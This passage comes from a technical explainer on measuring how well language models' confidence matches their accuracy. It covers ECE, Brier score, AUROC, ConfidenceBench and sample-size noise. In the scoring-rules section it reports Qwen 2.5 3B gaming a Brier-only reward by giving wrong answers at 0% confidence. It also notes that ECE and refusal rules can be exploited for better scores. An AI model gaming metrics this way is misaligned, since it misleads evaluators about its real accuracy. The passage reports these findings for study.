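The likely reason, according to Tao and colleagues, is that small models often ignored the instructions, and the judge gave those responses low confidence. Many of them were in fact wrong, so the judge was partly detecting bad responses rather than hedged ones. For the stronger models in the table, a plain number does about as well and needs no second model. Tao and colleagues also had to drop 17% of responses on average because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence from them, and these may well have differed from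 the rest.

This comparison doesn't show whether letter probabilities are better or worse than stated numbers, because its token measure covers the whole response. A model can assign high probability to the letter and low probability to the wording of its explanation, or the reverse. The difference between the two measures may also explain why Tao and colleagues found that post-training improved calibration in Qwen3 models, while Müller and colleagues, who looked only at the letters, found that instruction tuning usually damaged it.

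The prompt can also change which method performs better. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had already written, along with the models' stated confidence, and measured the token probability of those same answers after different prompts. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question, below the 0.702 of stated confidence, but 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. A study that reports "token confidence" without the exact prompt therefore omits a detail that can reverse its conclusion.

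### Reasoning before answering

If the model writes "100 − 25 = 75, so there are 75 numbers" before picking a letter, it will put almost all the probability on A, because A fits the text it has just written. The letter's probability then mostly measures whether the letter follows from the reasoning rather than whether the reasoning is right.

In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the MMLU questions twice, once asking for only a letter and once asking for at least three steps of reasoning first. Reasoning raised accuracy, but it also raised every model's average confidence, and confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B. It fell slightly for GPT-4o, from 0.13 to 0.11, and also fell for GPT-4o mini.

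Those two improvements seem to come from better answers rather than better confidence. When Fu and colleagues looked only at questions where a model picked the same option both times, reasoning made ECE worse in all seven models, including GPT-4o (from 0.07 to 0.09). The letter's probability was still somewhat informative about whether the answer was correct. In one example, a model gave the letter 94% after reasoning to a wrong answer and over 99% after correct reasoning.

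All seven were ordinary models told to reason. Models trained to reason vary more. Müller and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early and put nearly all the probability on its letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 discussed several options at length, and their letter probabilities stayed more spread out. These probabilities were about as well calibrated as those of the corresponding base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain the variation, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the training details.

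For other models, reasoning can change which method is best. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compares methods on models that answer questions about images. Without reasoning, the probability of the answer had the lowest ECE in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. With reasoning, sampling agreement had the lowest in 13 of 16.

Kumaran found a similar change for stated confidence. In four models without reasoning, letter probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. In reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of the seven cases where both were available, so neither measure had a clear lead. Reasoning also seems to improve stated confidence. Tao and colleagues found that models with a reasoning mode were better calibrated and gave over 20% fewer highly overconfident answers.

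It also matters whether the tester asks for confidence before or after the model reasons. *CALIBER* treats the two as different quantities. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate its chance of solving the question. Afterwards, it can judge a particular answer, and its confidence should be lower than before if it noticed a mistake along the way.

### Is a stated number a real estimate?

A model could state "90%" because its internal activity reflects that the answer is probably right, or because "90%" usually follows a request for confidence. There is good evidence that the first happens at least sometimes. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They copied the model's internal activity at the token just after a low-confidence answer to the same position after a high-confidence answer. The model then stated a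 lower confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying activity from one high-confidence answer to another had no comparable effect, and neither did changing the activity at the following token. So the model seems to form an estimate as it finishes its answer, then use that estimate when the prompt asks for a number. The estimate also contained information that the token probabilities did not.

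That information might not be about whether the answer is right. In Kumaran's later experiments, models answered a question, stated their confidence, and then chose between showing the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". The stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

This alone doesn't prove much, because if a model withholds every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence will be a very good predictor of whether it answers, even if that confidence is an honest but noisy estimate of correctness. So Kumaran took the confidence models stated in phrases, removed the part that letter probabilities could account for, and tested what was left. In models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model would answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, at chance,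 so it added no information about which answers were right. The test is less convincing for reasoning models, where letter probabilities are a poor measure of the evidence for an answer.

Part of the overconfidence seems to arise when the model produces the number. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced it to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, in two models of about 3 billion parameters. By shifting the activity of ten of these components in Qwen2.5 3B, they cut its ECE on factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111. This was the best result from six shift strengths tested on the same questions, so it probably overstates the improvement somewhat, but all six strengths at least halved the ECE.

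A model's measured confidence also depends on whose answer it is judging. Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer was true or false and read the probability of "True". Their largest model was well calibrated on answers taken from multiple-choice questions, except at the extremes. It had more trouble with its own answers, and without worked examples it usually gave "True" a probability close to 50%. Chat models are overconfident in their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presents the same answer as either the model's or the user's, and Kim and Kang cite its finding that a chat model is more confident when the answer is its own. In Kim and Kang's tests, stated confidence barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one that another model had given.

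Changes in wording have a smaller effect, at least in strong models. *Look It Up* (2025) reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the confidence scores that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave under two phrasings of the request, on 100 questions. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that stated confidence is less robust to rewording the request for confidence than to rewording the request for an answer, and that models of up to 32 billion parameters have more trouble with this. A high correlation suggests that both phrasings rank the answers similarly, but it doesn't show that the scores are calibrated. If one phrasing made every score 15 points higher, the correlation would be perfect, but at most one of the two versions could be calibrated.

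*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that fluent reasoning may also push the number up. So a stated 90% is probably a real internal signal that the model has converted into a number by following a learned pattern. The signal can help to rank answers, but only a comparison with the answer key can show how often a particular model, under a particular prompt, is correct when it states 90%.

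## Computing calibration and reading the result

To measure calibration, a tester needs to know the model's confidence in each answer and whether that answer was right. Several thousand such pairs are too many to read directly, so testers summarize them in a chart or a single number, though the usual numbers measure different things.

### Drawing a reliability diagram

Suppose a model answers 20 questions and gets 12 right. The table groups the answers into *bins* of similar confidence and gives all figures as percentages.

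| Bin | Confidence, right answers | Confidence, wrong answers | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–40 | 30, 35 | 25, 30 | 30 | 50 |
| 41–60 | 50, 55 | 45, 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 61–80 | 70, 75 | 75, 80 | 75 | 50 |
| 81–100 | 90, 95, 95, 95, 100, 100 | 90, 95 | 95 | 75 |

A *reliability diagram* plots the last two columns, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If the model were perfectly calibrated, every point would lie on the diagonal. Here the model is underconfident at 30% confidence, where the point lies above the diagonal, and overconfident at 75% and 95%, where the points lie below it.

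Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used such diagrams to compare image classifiers. An old 5-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while a newer 110-layer network was more accurate but substantially overconfident. They point out that the diagrams don't show how many answers each bin holds. In the example, the top bin has eight answers and the other three have four each, but all four points look equally important.

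Diagrams of the same results can also differ depending on how testers draw them. Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions in each bin instead of making the bins equally wide. Their diagrams also include the probability of every option, not only the chosen one, so most of the predictions plotted for a four-option test are for options the model did not choose.

### Four measures and what they miss

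The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For n answers in M bins,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, and acc and conf are their accuracy and average confidence. The gaps in the example are 20, 0, 25 and 20 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17.

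ECE depends on the number of bins. The same 20 answers give an ECE of 0.09 with a single bin and 0.245 with ten bins of equal width, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a wide bin. The number of bins can also change which model looks better. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured a set of image classifiers with five bins and then with 2,000, and the relationship between calibration error and prediction quality reversed. An ECE reported without the number of bins is therefore hard to compare with other ECEs.

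ECE also doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. The *signed confidence gap* does:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)$$

Here p_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The gap is average confidence minus accuracy, which in the example is 69% − 60%, or +9 points. A gap of zero is weak evidence of good calibration, since a model could be far too confident on half the questions and far too cautious on the other half. The sign of the gap depends on the order of subtraction. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) subtracts confidence from accuracy, so its negative values mean overconfidence.

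The *Brier score* needs no bins:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. The 20 answers score 0.253. This score alone doesn't show whether the confidence was too high or too low, whether it failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, or whether the questions were hard for the model. Some papers use an older version that adds up the squared differences for all the options. It runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

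*AUROC* compares every right answer with every wrong one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

The example has 12 × 8 = 96 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 61 of them and the two tie in 7, so the AUROC is (61 + 3.5)/96, or 0.67. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model could inflate them all by the same amount and keep the same score. For this reason, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers AUROC less useful for deployment. This seems too harsh, because a clinic with enough nurses to check a tenth of a chatbot's answers needs to know which tenth to check, and the order is enough for that.

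### Two models with no calibration error

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. The constant model reports 70% confidence every time. The two-level model reports 95% on half the questions and 45% on the other half, and is right at exactly those rates.

| Measure | Constant model | Two-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Signed gap | 0 | 0 |
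| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.1475 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.80 |

These models have the same accuracy, ECE and signed gap, but only the two-level model's confidence scores help a user decide which answers to check. Of its 300 wrong answers, 275 have 45% confidence, so a user who checks every answer at that level, half of the total, will find 92% of the mistakes. With the constant model, a user who checks half of the answers has to pick them at random and will find about 150 of the 300 mistakes.

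The Brier score tells the models apart because it measures both calibration and discrimination. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives this step by step. Take a group of answers that all have confidence p, of which a share q are right. Their average squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term (p − q)² is the squared calibration gap. The rest, q(1 − q), is the error that remains when the confidence is exactly right. Averaging over all groups and rearranging splits the score into three parts:

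$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

*Reliability* is the average of (p − q)² over all answers. Lower values are better, which makes the name confusing. *Resolution* is the average of (q − a)², where a is the model's overall accuracy. It measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around a, which is a kind of discrimination. *Uncertainty* is a(1 − a), so it depends only on accuracy.

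Both models have a reliability term of 0 and an uncertainty term of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The constant model has only one group, so its resolution is 0. In the two-level model, each group's accuracy is 25 points from the overall 70%, so its resolution is 0.25² = 0.0625 and its Brier score is 0.21 − 0.0625 = 0.1475.

Sources of confidence with similar ECE can differ in resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three sources. ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for a measure from the model's internal activity, and 0.043 for agreement in the model's behaviour, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. But agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. Some of that gap may come from the questions, since the pooled figures cover a different set for each source.

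Because ECE can be deceptively low in such cases, Müller and colleagues print a calibration plot beside every ECE.

The three-part formula can show why one source of confidence scores better than another. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with a *probe*, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity. The probe had almost no calibration error and separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence, which was too high. The formula is exact only if all the answers in each bin have the same confidence. With ten bins, its result differed from the true Brier score of stated confidence by 0.003 to 0.006.

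### Which scores reward honesty?

If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected Brier score is 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.33 for reporting 90%. For a reported probability p and a true chance q, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The model's report affects only the second term, so the model gets the lowest (best) expected score by reporting the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

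ECE lacks this property. A model that could give its doubtful answers lower confidence can instead report its overall accuracy for every answer and still get a near-perfect ECE in expectation. On a real test, doing this usually improves the score. Hartline, Hu and Wu prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) that replacing every confidence with the average confidence never increases ECE, whichever answers turn out to be correct. In the 20-answer example, reporting 69% for every answer would cut the ECE from 0.17 to 0.09, but the AUROC would fall from 0.67 to 0.5.

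Because of chance, even a perfectly calibrated model will rarely get exactly 80% right in its 80% bin, and ECE counts every such deviation as an error. A model that spreads its answers over many bins has fewer in each, so the deviations are larger. The reasoning of Lu and colleagues implies that a calibrated model that uses ten bins evenly will have about three times as much of this chance error as one that puts every answer in a single bin.

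Hartline and colleagues propose a measure that fixes the problem. It splits the answers at a confidence level, adds up confidence minus outcome on each side, and sums the squares of the two totals. It then divides by the square of the number of answers and averages over all possible splitting levels. Chance adds the same amount to the expected score however the model spreads its confidence, so hiding information no longer helps.

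The Brier score also has a loophole when it covers only the chosen answer. A model can get a perfect score of 0 by choosing a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence in it. Tan and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with the Brier score as its only reward. Its accuracy on the easy questions of a mathematics dataset was 0.03%, compared with 95.4% for a version rewarded only for right answers. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

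Adding a fixed reward for a right answer closes the loophole, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proves that the combination favours answers that are accurate and well calibrated. With that reward, Tan and colleagues' model got 95.3% of the easy questions right. A tester who measures a model without training it can guard against the problem by reporting accuracy alongside the Brier score.

### ConfidenceBench

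ConfidenceBench uses the Brier score as its main measure. Matthew ffrench-Constant, its first author, wrote its 200 private four-option questions by hand, 50 in each of four groups:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table.
- High-precision mathematics, such as multiplying the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and rounding the result.
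- Word lookup in well-known texts, such as the Harry Potter novels.
- Unknowable questions, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times. The prompt required a letter and "a probability that your answer is correct", written as a whole number from 0 to 100, in a fixed format. It defined 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Its example was answer A with probability 75. These hints may affect the results. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for instance, gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or above 80%.

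The table shows the human volunteer and nine of the models. The "constant" column, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the Brier score each would have got by reporting its own overall accuracy every time.

| | Answers counted | Accuracy | Brier | Brier if constant | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 600 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 600 | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
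| Human volunteer | 200 | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 577 | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 488 | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 600 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 591 | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 561 | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 600 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
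| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 600 | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but five others were better calibrated by ECE. GPT-5 at standard effort had the lowest ECE. These differences are small enough that they could be chance with only 200 questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated because its Brier score was the lowest before rounding.

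The "constant" column is better evidence that Claude's confidence was more useful than Gemini's. Claude's Brier score was 44% below what a constant confidence would have given, and Gemini's was 28% below. Gemini achieved its Brier score of 0.103 largely by getting more questions right. The volunteer did best of the three, at 50% below. The volunteer's accuracy is uncertain because the reported scores for the four groups average 66%, not 70.5%, but the volunteer still does best if the accuracy was 66%.

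The benchmark's random baseline of 0.1875, for guessing and reporting 25% every time, is harder to beat than it seems. The constant model from the earlier example was perfectly calibrated and 70% accurate, yet it scored 0.21, which is worse than the guesser. The uncertainty term is largest at 50% accuracy, so it is smaller for the guesser, at 25%, than for the constant model, at 70%. Of the five models that missed the baseline, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored somewhat better than they would have by always reporting their own accuracy as their confidence. By the same comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about level, Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly worse, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was much worse.

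On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually reported about 25% confidence but guessed right considerably more often. The wrong options may have been less plausible than the right ones, in which case a good guesser should report more than 25%.

An early version of the benchmark, described on the ConfidenceBench web page, had 100 questions and its own scale, from −10,000 to 1,000. A human tester scored 397, compared with −574 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and −2,038 for GPT-4o. In the 2026 version, the two best models scored slightly higher than the human volunteer.

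### How ConfidenceBench counts refusals

ConfidenceBench counts any response without a readable letter from A to D as a refusal. Most refusals were on word-lookup questions, usually because of copyright concerns. The paper states that it scores a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which is meant to avoid inflating the scores of models that refuse hard questions.

The results table leaves out refusals, so it counts only 488 of GPT-5 Nano's 600 responses. The accuracies confirm this. If the table had included a random answer for every refusal, each model's accuracy would be a whole number divided by 600. GPT-5 at standard effort has an accuracy of 0.766, which isn't possible with 600 answers, because 459/600 is 0.765 and 460/600 rounds to 0.767. The Brier scores probably leave out refusals too.

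If so, the stated rule would raise GPT-5 Nano's Brier score from 0.133 to about 0.143. It would lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0.227 to about 0.224, since each refusal would add only 0.1875 on average. Under that rule, a badly calibrated model improves its score by refusing. Anyone comparing scores from this benchmark should check which rule produced them.

### One response or many?

ConfidenceBench asks for an answer and a probability together, so each probability refers to one particular answer. But a model that samples its words may answer the same question differently next time. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish two kinds of calibration in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. *Response calibration* compares the model's confidence with whether one given answer was right. *Capability calibration* compares its confidence with its expected accuracy on the question,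 meaning the share of its answers that would be right over very many attempts.

Suppose the model answers the question about the list 25, 26, ..., 100 with 75 in 80% of attempts and with 76, the right answer, in 20%. The ideal confidence is 0% in the response "75", 100% in the response "76", and 20% in the model's capability on this question.

If the model reports 20% before every attempt, its capability Brier score is 0. Its average response Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, because no fixed number can match outcomes that vary. Yang and colleagues prove that the two scores always differ by the variance of correctness:

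$$\text{Brier}_{\text{capability}} = E[\text{Brier}_{\text{response}}] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$$

where N is the number of questions and μ_i is the expected accuracy on question i. If the tester always takes the letter with the highest probability, the model gives the same answer every time. Each μ_i is then 0 or 1, and the two scores are equal. They differ when the model samples its answers or reasons in a different way on each attempt.

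Capability calibration takes more work to measure. Yang and colleagues sampled 100 responses per question to estimate expected accuracy. They also prompted three open models for the probability that they would answer each MMLU question correctly, without showing them an answer. The Brier scores were 0.080 for gpt-oss-20b, 0.126 for Qwen3 8B and 0.156 for Olmo 3 7B.

All three easily beat the paper's very weak baseline, which picks a confidence at random between 0 and 100%. Always reporting 50% would have scored about 0.22, 0.20 and 0.17 on the same questions, and Olmo did only slightly better than that. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict the same target, the fraction of their own sampled answers that would be right. The predictions worked well on familiar types of question but were often poorly calibrated on new ones.

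A clinic deciding whether to show a patient a particular answer needs response calibration. Capability calibration is more useful for decisions made before the model answers, such as whether to send the question to a cheap model or how many attempts to make. Yang and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems by predicting the chance that Olmo would get at least one right answer in 64 attempts. Predictions based on perfect knowledge of whether a single sampled answer was right had a mean squared error of 0.080, compared with 0.015 for those from a probe that saw only the question and was trained to predict expected accuracy.

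## How many questions a calibration claim needs

Even a perfectly calibrated model will show some ECE by chance, and this error is larger when the test has fewer questions. On a test of 100 questions, it can exceed the miscalibration the tester is looking for.

### The ECE of a perfectly calibrated model

Suppose a bin holds ten answers at 80% confidence, and each has an 80% chance of being right. On average eight will be right, but seven or nine are also likely, and either result gives a gap of 10 percentage points between confidence and observed accuracy. More generally, if a bin holds m answers at confidence p, and each has probability p of being right, the observed accuracy varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m).

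Over many tests the positive and negative gaps would cancel, but ECE uses their absolute values, so they add up. When a gap follows a normal distribution centred on zero, its average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation:

$$E\,\bigl|\text{acc} - \text{conf}\bigr| \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

Suppose the model's confidence spreads evenly from 25% to 100% and the tester divides that range into ten equal bins. With 100 questions, each bin holds ten answers. The expected gap is 12.6 points in the bin around 50% and 4.8 points in the top bin. The average over all ten is 10.7 points, so noise alone gives an ECE of about 0.107. This noise falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions, to 0.027 with 1,534 questions and 0.009 with 14,042.

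The exact figures depend on the bins and on the model. If the ten bins covered the whole range from 0 to 100%, the lowest two would be empty and the figure for 100 questions would be 0.095. The noise is lower for a strong model that gives most of its answers with confidence near 100%, because p(1 − p) is small there.

### Small subjects look badly calibrated

Ten MMLU subjects, including abstract algebra, have 100 test questions each, while professional law has 1,534 and the whole test has 14,042. A perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread confidence would therefore have an ECE about four times as high in abstract algebra as in law. A researcher who ranks subjects by raw ECE partly ranks them by size, and could mistake the effect of a small sample for poor calibration.

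The next table adds two overconfident models with the same spread of confidence. If noise had no effect, the three columns would read 0, 0.05 and 0.15 in every row.

| Questions | Perfectly calibrated | 5 points overconfident | 15 points overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| 1,534 | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.150 |
| 14,042 | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.150 |

A model that is 5 percentage points overconfident on every law question gets a calibration error of 0.053 in law, half of what a perfectly calibrated model gets in abstract algebra.

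On 100 questions, noise adds 0.107 to the perfect model's ECE but only 0.022 to the worst model's. When every bin has a large positive gap, chance makes some gaps larger and others smaller, and these changes mostly cancel in the average. Noise raises ECE only where it is strong enough to reverse a gap's sign.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They constructed realistic cases with a known calibration error and compared it with the usual binned ECE. The binned ECE was most biased for perfectly calibrated models.

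The bias also distorts the measured benefit of recalibration. Suppose a tester fully corrects the model that is 5 points overconfident. On 100 questions, its expected ECE falls from 0.118 to 0.107, so a true improvement of 0.05 is measured as 0.011. Roelofs and colleagues warn that the bias can lead testers to choose the wrong recalibration method and end up with a poorly calibrated model.

### Experiments with fewer questions

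Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, measured the effect of sample size on a language model. Their test has 771 sentences in which DeepSeek-8B, a small open model, has to prefer either a male or a female pronoun. An answer counts as right if it matches the human label for which gender the sentence's stereotype favours. They drew 100 random subsets at each of five sizes:

| Sentences | Average ECE | Standard deviation |
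|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
| 150 | 0.243 | 0.018 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 |

The average falls by only 0.023, as expected for a model with an ECE of 0.240 on the full set. The spread is the bigger problem, because with 50 sentences two testers could easily report 0.22 and 0.30 for the same model.

The standard deviation of 0.008 in the last row is too low. Two random subsets of 500 out of 771 sentences share about 324, so their results are more alike than results from two fresh sets would be. The standard correction for this overlap raises the standard deviation to about 0.013.

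The same problem affects a larger experiment by Tao and colleagues. They had GPT-4.1 mini answer all 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, then drew subsets containing 10% to 90% of the questions, 50 of each size. In subsets with about half the questions or more, ECE and AUROC stayed close to their values on the full set.

Half of MMLU-Pro is still about 6,000 questions, so these results don't support using small tests. The full-set value is also only an estimate. It would typically differ from the value on an unlimited number of similar questions by about as much as a random half differs from the full set. For this model, that difference is small, roughly 0.004.

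Tao and colleagues ran the experiment because they had dropped responses that did not follow the required format, up to 5,000 for the smallest Qwen3 model. The experiment suggests that losing thousands of questions at random does little harm. But a weak model probably breaks the format more often on questions it finds hard, and testing random subsets doesn't measure how losing more of those questions affects the result.

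### How many labels does a comparison need?

Many calibration claims say which of two models is better calibrated. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many questions with known answers such a comparison needs. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on three multiple-choice tests. For each subset size, they drew 1,000 random subsets of the questions. They looked for the smallest size at which the base version had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) in at least 97.5% of the subsets.

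Eight of the nine comparisons needed between 48 and 197 questions. So few were enough because most of the differences were very large. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B had an expected calibration error of 0.009 before tuning and 0.261 after it, and 48 questions were enough to tell the two apart. The tuned models also reasoned before answering while the base models did not, which may have widened the gap.

The ninth comparison looks more like the ones people usually care about. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the two versions of Ministral 3 8B had ECEs of 0.135 and 0.169, and Kong and colleagues needed 750 questions to tell them apart. That number is probably too low, because they drew their subsets from only about 1,220 questions, so the subsets overlapped. They also tested no size between 500 and 750. Allowing for both, the equivalent number of fresh questions is between 850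 and 1,950.

Halving the difference between two models generally quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. The best models on ConfidenceBench have ECEs of 0.067 and 0.069, a difference of 0.002.

### A finding from 47 questions

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* tests whether longer reasoning makes a model overconfident. Llama 3.1 8B answered 47 trick questions with four amounts of reasoning, three times each. ECE was 0.044 with no reasoning, 0.104 with brief, 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning. The paper concludes that calibration does not simply decline as reasoning gets longer, and that it was worst with brief reasoning.

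Only 574 of the 1,368 responses across all the paper's experiments were usable, leaving some 40 to 50 for each amount of reasoning. The paper describes its ECE estimates as "indicative rather than precise" and recommends a repeat with at least 500 questions. With 47 questions and evenly spread confidence, noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.16, higher than all four published values.

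A worse problem, which more questions would not fix, is that two figures in the results table can't both be right. For the model with no reasoning, the table gives an average confidence 49.3 points above accuracy but an ECE of only 0.044, or 4.4 points. The signed confidence gap averages the gaps in the bins with their signs, and ECE averages them without, so ECE can never be smaller than the size of the signed gap.

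If the published accuracies and signed gaps are correct, the ECE was at least 0.49 with no reasoning and at most 0.29 with brief reasoning. The second bound holds because average confidence with brief reasoning was 98%, which left almost no room for underconfidence. No reasoning would then have given the worst calibration, and brief reasoning would have improved it.

### Repeated runs are not new questions

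The reasoning study gives a standard deviation for each ECE, but calculates it from three runs on the same 47 questions. ConfidenceBench does the same with its 200 questions, reporting Brier scores (± standard deviation) of 0.103 ± 0.006 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.103 ± 0.012 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

That number measures how much the score changes when the same model answers the same questions again, not how much it would change if the author had written a different set of 200 questions of the same kind. Perhaps he happened to pick several Harry Potter chapters whose fifth word Claude knew. Claude would then do well on those questions, with identical results in every run.

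The published scores are enough to set an upper limit on this second kind of error. Each squared error lies between 0 and 1, and numbers in that range with an average of b have a variance of at most b(1 − b). The standard error of an average Brier score of 0.103 on 200 questions is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.103 \times 0.897}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

The limit applies to a model that is always completely certain, so the real figure is lower, perhaps by a third or a half. It is still several times the difference between the two models' score of 0.103 and the human volunteer's 0.105. The benchmark results therefore don't show which of the three is best calibrated, or even which would have the lowest Brier score on a new set of questions.

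Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a more extreme example. Its three runs gave almost identical scores (0.145 ± 0.001), but the standard error from the choice of questions could be as large as 0.025. A reader who takes ± 0.001 as the uncertainty of the score could underestimate that uncertainty by a factor of 25.

More runs can't make up for too few questions. Three runs of 200 questions produce 600 responses, but a tester who treats them as answers to 600 different questions will underestimate the standard error. Even a thousand runs would only give a precise measure of how the model does on those 200 questions.

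Some score differences on ConfidenceBench are unlikely to come from sampling error alone. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, which is about 2.5 standard errors from 0.103 even if both scores' standard errors are at their upper limits. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is even further from 0.103.

The claim by ffrench-Constant and colleagues that reasoning effort predicts calibration quality is harder to judge. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. High effort did slightly worse than standard, and the difference between low and standard is smaller than the upper limit on its standard error. A question-by-question comparison might settle the matter, but the paper reports only totals.

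### Better bins and bias correction

The easiest improvement is to put the same number of answers in every bin. Equal-width bins often leave some with only two or three answers, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is mostly noise. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave a more accurate estimate for every binned method they tested. The change may be small in practice. When Tao and colleagues repeated their study of 80 models with bins that adapt to the data, the results closely matched their ordinary ECEs.

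The boundaries of equal-count bins differ from model to model, which makes reliability diagrams harder to compare. Equal-count bins also work poorly when a model gives nearly every answer the same confidence, and they leave much of the bias in place. In the example with evenly spread confidence, equal-width bins already hold equal numbers of answers, yet the perfect model still gets 0.107.

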